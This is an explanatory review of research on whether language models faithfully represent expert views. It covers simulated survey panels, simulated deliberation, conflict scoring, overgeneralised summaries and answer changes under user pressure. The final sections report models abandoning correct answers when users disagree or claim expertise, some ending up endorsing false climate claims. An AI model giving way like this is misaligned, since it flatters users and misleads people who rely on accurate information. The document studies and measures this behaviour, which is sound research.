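A description of someone's job may contain too little information to predict their opinions. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, could test this because they had individual answers from the same people over many years. Since 2002, a quarterly survey has asked chief financial officers (CFOs) to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play the CFO who gave each of 6,075 responses. The prompt described the company, set a cut-off date for information, and included any earlier ratings from the same person.

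The individual ratings have never been public, so the model couldn't have memorised them. Hindsight was a bigger worry, but the model seems not to have used information from after the cut-off date. Its ratings for an early 2020 survey, with a cut-off of 14 February, showed no sign of the coming pandemic.

Within a typical quarter, the simulated ratings were about 25% less spread out than the real ones, but the gap was much larger for CFOs answering for the first time. Their simulated spread was only 26% of the human one, compared with 90% for CFOs whose earlier ratings were in the prompt. The earlier ratings also helped the model most in predicting individuals' ratings. The company profile and a web search together explained about 10% of the variation in people's ratings, the person's own past ratings explained 31%, and all three together explained 38%.

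The low spread for first-time respondents is close to what reasonable best guesses would produce. If best guesses explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in a quantity, they are only $\sqrt{R^2}$ times as spread out as the quantity itself. With an $R^2$ of 0.10, that is 0.32, not far above 0.26. The model had little information about these people, so it gave most of them similar ratings. Asking three times with the same prompt usually produced nearly the same number. Such guesses can be reasonable for each person and still understate how much the group varies.

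For CFOs whose past ratings were in the prompt, the same formula predicts a spread of about 0.6 to 0.7, depending on how many ratings were included. The actual spread was 0.9, so some of that variation was error. When the model rated one of these CFOs ten points above another, the real difference averaged only six or seven points.

Simulated forecasters also depend on human answers. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) built personas from the education, employers and other details of real economic forecasters. Leaving these details out of the prompt increased the error of the simulated GDP forecasts by 4% to 15%, while leaving out the human panel's past median forecasts increased it by 53% to 757%.

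### Evidence that models can keep more variety

The best evidence against a problem specific to language models comes from a survey of the Taiwanese public. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's answers to 28 political questions and asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 others. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, on about 960 other people's answers.

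The random forest's predictions were 72% as spread out as the real answers. Two of the three language models did better, at 84% and 85%, and the third did worse, at 67%. Ku and colleagues conclude that the lost variety comes partly from predicting individuals from limited information, whatever the method. The variance formula supports this, because any method that makes a single best guess for each person leaves out the differences among people with the same input data.

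On a common scale, the results from the three studies look like this. The philosophers' figures are the square roots of the ratios between the variances:

| Simulated group | Information about each person in the prompt | Spread compared with humans (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, seven models | Career and specialisms | 0.65–0.83 |
| CFOs answering for the first time | Company profile and web search | 0.26 |
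| CFOs who had answered before | The same, plus their own past ratings | 0.90 |
| Taiwanese public, three language models | Demographics and 28 other answers | 0.67–0.85 |
| Taiwanese public, random forest | Demographics and 28 other answers | 0.72 |

The prompts in the Taiwanese study also helped the language models by giving them the share of the public that chose each answer. Someone simulating experts on a new question wouldn't have those shares, and wouldn't need the simulation to find out how experts divide if they did.

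The models' extra variety also came with lower accuracy. The best language model predicted 52.1% of answers exactly, compared with 58.3% for the random forest and 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, two of the three language models produced a wider spread than the real answers, but the three averaged 23% correct, compared with 56% for the random forest. An average spread can also hide particular questions on which the models' answers varied far less than the real ones. On whether a strong leader who can ignore parliament would be good, the language models' spread was between 32% and 46% of the spread of real answers.

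The study shows that a language model can preserve at least as much variety in opinion as other methods do. This result may not extend to experts, whose positions could depend on detailed arguments that a few survey answers can't capture.

### Simulated discussion between experts

Some researchers also have the simulated experts discuss a question until they agree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had an unusually direct way to check the outcome, because two education researchers had labelled 825 remarks by maths tutors by what the tutor was doing, such as giving a hint or praising the student. The two worked separately, then discussed the 336 remarks on which they differed and agreed on a label for each.

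He and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4o the experts' original labels on those 336 cases and had them debate for up to ten rounds. In one version, each copy also received a persona drawn from the matching expert's PhD thesis. The debates reached the experts' agreed label in 47.6% of cases with personas and 52.1% without them. The difference is about 15 cases, so the personas clearly didn't help, though they may not have done any harm. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would have been right half the time.

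Without the experts' labels, the simulated pair also disagreed too rarely, giving different labels to 110 of the 825 remarks (about 13%), while the real experts had differed on 41%. When He and colleagues tried four models, the choice of model affected the labels more than the choice of persona did. This was a small test with two experts, and models newer than GPT-4o might debate better.

Simulated groups also tend to agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 group discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each simulated member a real participant's initial answer. In like-for-like comparisons, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the real ones, and their consensus did not indicate whether their answer was right. The participants weren't experts,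 but the result is a reason not to treat simulated agreement as a forecast of real agreement.

Giving one panel member a forceful personality can make agreement look more reliable than it is. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) simulated clinical meetings that decided whether patients should have surgery, running each case three times. All three runs agreed in 50% of cases when the chair had no persona and in 85% when the chair was autocratic. But the autocratic chair also pushed most rulings to the same side, so runs that drew rulings at random in those proportions would have agreed in 81% of cases.

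Starting with more diverse personas doesn't make a simulated discussion work like a human one. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) built personas from groups of like-minded people in real citizens' assemblies, which made the simulated participants more diverse than the human ones. The human participants converged on which policies they preferred and, somewhat less, on the considerations behind those preferences, while the simulated participants converged only on the considerations.

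### When a simulated panel is worth having

If a good survey has already covered the question, a simulation can at best reproduce its result, so the reader would have no reason to prefer the simulation to the survey.

Simulating a panel is more tempting for a question like GET, where no count of specialists' views exists, but the result could depend mainly on whom the researcher puts on the panel. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists and 40% of neurologists would offer GET. On a real panel of 70 psychiatrists and 30 neurologists, 54% would be in favour. At temperature 0, a model that had these shares exactly right would answer yes for every psychiatrist and no for every neurologist, so the simulated panel would be 70% in favour. With 30 psychiatrists and 70 neurologists, the simulated panel would be 30% in favour, compared with 46% of a real one. Adding thousands more personas in the same proportions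 wouldn't correct the error, though it would make the result look more precise.

Sampling at a higher temperature would remove this error if the model's probabilities were right. But then the model must already have an accurate estimate of how each specialism divides, and asking for that estimate directly takes less computation and makes clear that the figure is an estimate. A simulated panel should therefore have to be more accurate than the direct estimate before anyone uses it. One could test this by withholding the results of some questions in a real survey of experts, having the model predict them both ways, and checking which predictions are closer. Shi and Haupt didn't make that comparison.

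The best-supported use of simulation is keeping an existing survey up to date. The simulated CFOs' average optimism each quarter followed the real average well. Together with an index of consumer sentiment, it explained 72% of the changes in the real average, so a model could give a provisional figure between surveys. But Graham and colleagues point out that the method's accuracy would probably decline without new human responses. Hansen and colleagues likewise recommend using simulated forecasters to supplement real ones. A similar use for philosophers or doctors would require a survey that questions the same people repeatedly, and the PhilPapers survey has run only twice.

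A researcher preparing a poll on GET could also have a model answer as a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a physiotherapist, and look for questions that the personas interpret differently or positions missing from the list of options. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* recommends the method for this kind of exploratory work. An assistant could also use personas to search for views that its first answer left out. It would have to find a real specialist who holds each view before including it, and it should leave the simulated vote count out of its answer.

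## Whether each view is reported faithfully and holds up under pressure

An answer can misstate a view even when a real specialist holds it. The model may change the meaning of what the specialist wrote, and may change it again if the user objects.

### Three levels of faithfulness

An attributed statement can be faithful at three levels:

- the cited source says it
- the named group holds it
- the people who hold the view would accept the wording

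Suppose an assistant lists the positions on graded exercise therapy and reports IQWiG's as "graded exercise therapy beat standard care in two trials". The cited source contains exactly that finding, but IQWiG would not accept it as a statement of its position, which is that nobody can yet reliably weigh the benefits against the harms.

A statement can also match its source but misdescribe the group, as it would if an assistant called the German fatigue guideline's 13–0 vote "unanimous".

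Software can check a statement against its source if it has the document. Checking whether a group holds a view takes a poll or a vote. Whether the wording represents a view faithfully is hardest to check, because someone has to ask the people who hold it, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did for OvertonBench. Their approval can't be the only standard, though. A critic of NICE might object to a sentence saying that the GET trials recorded harm poorly, even if it were true. People know best what they think, but not how strong their evidence is, so they should judge only the sentences that state their view.

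### ConflictScore

As the CONFLICTS benchmark showed, an answer can leave out a debate even when its sources support nearly everything in it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ConflictScore*. In September 2025, they asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, and it answered that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone. Some of the documents it retrieved supported this, but others listed exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. A check that looks for at least one supporting document would pass the answer.

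ConflictScore, released in June 2026, compares each part of an answer with each document separately. A language model splits the answer into short factual claims, then labels every document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The count score is the fraction of claims in conflict. The ratio score is the average, over all the claims, of

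$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|},$$

where $|D^+|$ is the number of documents that support the claim and $|D^-|$ the number that contradict it. Lower is better for both scores.

A document counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim, which rewards answers that acknowledge a dispute. For example, NICE's guideline supports the claim "doctors should not offer GET" and the critics' article contradicts it, so the claim's ratio is 1/2. The claim "NICE advises against GET, but some doctors would offer it" has a ratio of 0, because each document supports part of it.

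Neither the count score nor the ratio would be enough to test reports of expert opinion. If 97 documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the count score is the same as for an even split, so a model trained to lower it would learn to add caveats to settled claims. The ratio is better here, at about 0.01. The count score also doesn't penalise a claim that every document contradicts, because a claim with no support isn't "in conflict", so a model could improve its count score by adding false claims.

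Liu and colleagues used the scores to test whether better instructions help. They took 100 questions on which web pages conflict, gave three models the pages, and asked for a three-paragraph report on each topic. The plain prompt didn't mention conflict. The "balanced" prompt asked the model to hedge, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts, and a third prompt gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source. These are the average shares of claims in conflict:

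| Model | Plain | Balanced | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The balanced prompt lowered the share by only one or two points, which could be due to chance with 100 reports. The detailed rules made Qwen's score worse.

The scoring may be partly responsible. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed rules led models to write separate sentences like "A reports X" and "B reports Y". The software scores each sentence as a claim that takes one side, even if the whole report is balanced. But separate attributed sentences are a good way to show readers who holds which view. Using ConflictScore on expert reports would therefore require merging such sentences into one claim first, an option Liu and colleagues also suggest.

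The method worked better as a source of feedback. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully, Liu and colleagues told each model where its first answer conflicted with the retrieved pages and asked it to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only asked it to be careful with the evidence. Three other models gained 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

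The feedback could also mislead a model. One question was whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The answer key says that only importing and selling it are illegal, and a model that had got this right switched to the wrong answer because several pages said that chewing is illegal too. ConflictScore treats a page that repeats a common mistake as just as reliable as a specialist's article.

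### Summaries that claim more than the study

An answer can acknowledge every conflict and still overstate what each side found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

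- The summary drops a quantity or a restriction to certain people, as when "75% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve".
- It moves a result from the past to the present. In one trial, drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats of a certain kind. The summary said that coffee "does not" significantly increase them.
- It turns a finding into advice. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of" the Mediterranean diet, and the summary said that the diet "should be considered".

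Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The models' summaries of them did so far more often:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common for all of these except Claude. Across the whole study, this instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and nobody knows why. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the odds by 76%. Expert-written summaries of the full articles, from *NEJM Journal Watch*, were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

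These percentages are not error rates, because Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions, some of which are surely true. An assistant could reasonably tell a patient what a past trial means for her now, and would be unfaithful only if it attributed that broader conclusion to researchers who had not drawn it.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and there doesn't seem to be a published replication with later ones. In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) instead studied how people and models interpret such broad statements. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Each conclusion appeared in a broad form, such as "statins reduce the risk of major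 adverse cardiovascular events", in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might".

Laypeople rated the broad statements as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. So wording that specialists accept may still mislead a patient, who will take "statins reduce the risk" to cover more people than a cardiologist would. A faithful report needs to include whom the researchers studied, even if specialists would leave that detail out.

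### Papers that exaggerate their own results

Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text, so a summary that repeated an exaggerated abstract would count as faithful. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure exaggeration in the papers themselves, using 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models looked for evidence in the rest of each paper and scored each claim from 0 (the evidence fully supports its wording) to 1 (the claim is clearly overstated).

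The models also rescored the claims after reading the peer reviewers' comments on the papers. The score rose in 51.0% of cases and fell in 32.6%, but the average rise was only 0.028. As a check, two evaluators with PhD-level training rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is reasonable for a judgment of degree, though 30 claims is a small sample. The papers also came from one field, and James and colleagues used only papers that had received the same overall score from every reviewer.

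An assistant could use this kind of check before reporting what a camp has shown. If researchers write in an abstract that a treatment "works" but their tables show a small gain in one trial, the assistant can attribute the claim to them and add what they measured.

### How a missing qualifier changes a dispute

Dropping a qualifier can make experts seem to disagree when they don't. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, LLaMA 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial had concluded that the drug, taken once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A specialist who says that nobody knows whether the drug is safe to take for ten years would agree with the trial but contradict the summary. An assistant that had only the summary would wrongly report that she disagreed with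 the trial.

Shortening two positions can erase the disagreement between them. NICE and its critics both accept personalised exercise for some patients with ME/CFS, but they disagree about whether clinics should offer graded exercise therapy (GET). An assistant could shorten both positions to "supports exercise for some patients" and wrongly conclude that the two sides agree.

The more studies an answer draws on, the more chances it has to broaden a study's conclusion. Given a plain request, ChatGPT-4.5 did this in 26 of its 100 summaries of medical abstracts. If it did so independently at that rate, an answer based on five studies would broaden at least one conclusion 78% of the time ($1 - 0.74^5$). Many of these changes would be harmless, but the risk is a reason to briefly record, for each position, who the patients were, what treatment they had and for how long. The model could then compare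 positions only where they concern the same patients and treatment.

### When the user reveals a belief

A faithful report of how experts divide should stay the same no matter who asks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) reports that models fail a similar test on the PluralEval benchmark, which compares answers with crowd discussions. Coverage fell systematically once the prompt revealed what the user believed.

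The benchmark covers subjective questions and the views of ordinary people. If the same thing happens with expert opinion, a patient who mentions that GET made her worse will see fewer of the experts' positions than someone who asks neutrally, even though she may most need to know that specialists disagree.

A model can legitimately give different users different answers. A patient with severe ME/CFS should hear that IQWiG found no suitable data for people like her, because her illness changes the question in a way that her opinion of NICE does not. A developer could test whether beliefs affect the answer by asking the model what share of experts holds each view, once for each of two users who differ only in what they believe. If one user gets 60/30/10 and the other gets 75/20/5, the total variation distance between the answers is 0.15, when it should be zero.

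### Changing an answer after an expert disagrees

Users also contradict models openly, and some cite an expert. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (November 2026), Tang and Lin tested how models respond. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they asked it to reconsider. They either gave no reason, said that another assistant had given the opposite answer, or added that this assistant specialised in the field. They gave no argument for the other assistant's answer.

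Reconsidering is useful if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Let $a$ be the share of initial answers that are correct, $h$ the rate at which the model changes correct answers, and $b$ the rate at which it changes wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,b - a\,h,$$

which is positive only if $b/h > a/(1-a)$. A model that starts at 90% has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. These are the results when the dissenter was a specialist:

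| Model | Initially correct | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Older models, 1,989 questions* | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | −1.9 |
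| *Newer models, up to 250 questions* | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | −8.8 |
| Grok-4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | +0.4 |

All five older models lost accuracy. Most of the newer ones changed fewer correct answers, but GPT-5.6-terra behaved much like GPT-4o-mini. Tang and Lin don't rank the two groups against each other because the newer models were given fewer questions and differently worded prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model that didn't lose accuracy. It corrected four wrong answers and changed three correct ones to wrong ones, a net gain of one question.

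Labelling the dissenter "specialised" explains only some of the cases in which models abandoned correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 22.0% of its correct answers even when the dissenter was anonymous, and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed slightly more of its correct answers for an anonymous dissenter than for a specialist. To isolate the effect of the label, Tang and Lin had anonymous and specialist dissenters give the same two-sentence argument. The label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three older models and by an average of 2.0 points in the four newer ones.

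Models also responded to the dissenter's stated reliability. When the prompt added that the specialist "may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4's rate of changed answers fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. This is sensible if the description is true, but a model usually can't check that.

Models handled dissent without reasons better when they were told to change their answer only if the excerpt supported the change. Across three models, the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones fell from 171 to 76, while the number of wrong answers corrected rose from 39 to 45. The instruction helped less when the dissenter gave an argument, and in that test it made no significant difference to the newer models.

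### Climate answers under pushback

Tang and Lin's test provided the model with the evidence. *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, published by UNESCO and University College London (UCL) in November 2026, tested how models respond when a user disputes established climate science. Models answered about 90% of the climate questions correctly in English, according to Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models by disagreeing, pretending to be experts, and arguing from made-up evidence.

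Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Some models ended up endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

The press coverage has its own faithfulness problem, because two reports apply the same figure to different things. Das writes that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, writes that eight out of ten models changed their responses when users mildly disagreed. Das's version is probably right, because Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, says that all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. If every lost point of accuracy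 was a concession, models abandoned roughly a quarter of the answers at the first objection.

Illingworth points out that the report gives no separate results for each of the 15 models, so readers can't look up the one they use. He ran a similar test, with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all kept to their answers after the first objection, and Claude and Gemini called the claims false throughout. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying that the claim was false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth had said he was a climate scientist. The test suggests that models differ a good deal, but it covered only three claims and doesn't refute the UNESCO result.

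Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, blames an incentive for models to agree with their users. Post-training could create this incentive if raters prefer answers that match their own views.

### Giving in to pressure and learning from an expert

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on the UNESCO test, but it would be useless to a specialist who had found a real mistake. Whether a model changes its answer should depend on whether the objection offers evidence.

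Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions of some kind, and a specialist who judges independently is right on 80%. When they disagree, the odds that the model is right fall from 9 to 1 to

$$9 \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.25 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 69%. The model should keep its answer but express much less confidence in it. It should switch because of the dissent alone only if the specialist is more reliable than it is. An objection that the user would have made anyway is no evidence and shouldn't change even the model's confidence.

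When the dissenter gives reasons, the model has to judge them, and models are not yet good at this. In another part of the UNESCO and UCL study, researchers gave models new information and asked whether it supported or contradicted established findings. Even the strongest systems averaged 75%, according to Kitson.

A report of expert opinion is easier to defend under pressure than a verdict. If a neurologist tells an assistant that NICE is wrong about GET, she may be right, but NICE still advises against GET. Her published dissent would be a reason to add her to the count. If 97 of 100 specialists had agreed, adding her as a dissenter would lower the share from 97% to 96%. If she defended a position nobody else had taken, the model should consider adding it to the list. A stranger's unverified claim to be a climate scientist justifies neither change.

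Tang and Lin, like the UNESCO researchers, scored answers to factual questions, so their results don't show whether a model's account of how experts divide would hold up under the same pressure. A developer could test this by asking for such an account and then pushing back in different ways. The model should keep its account unchanged when the user merely disagrees, claims expertise or presents invented evidence. If the user cites a real paper by a specialist whose position is missing, the model should add that position and leave the others as they were.
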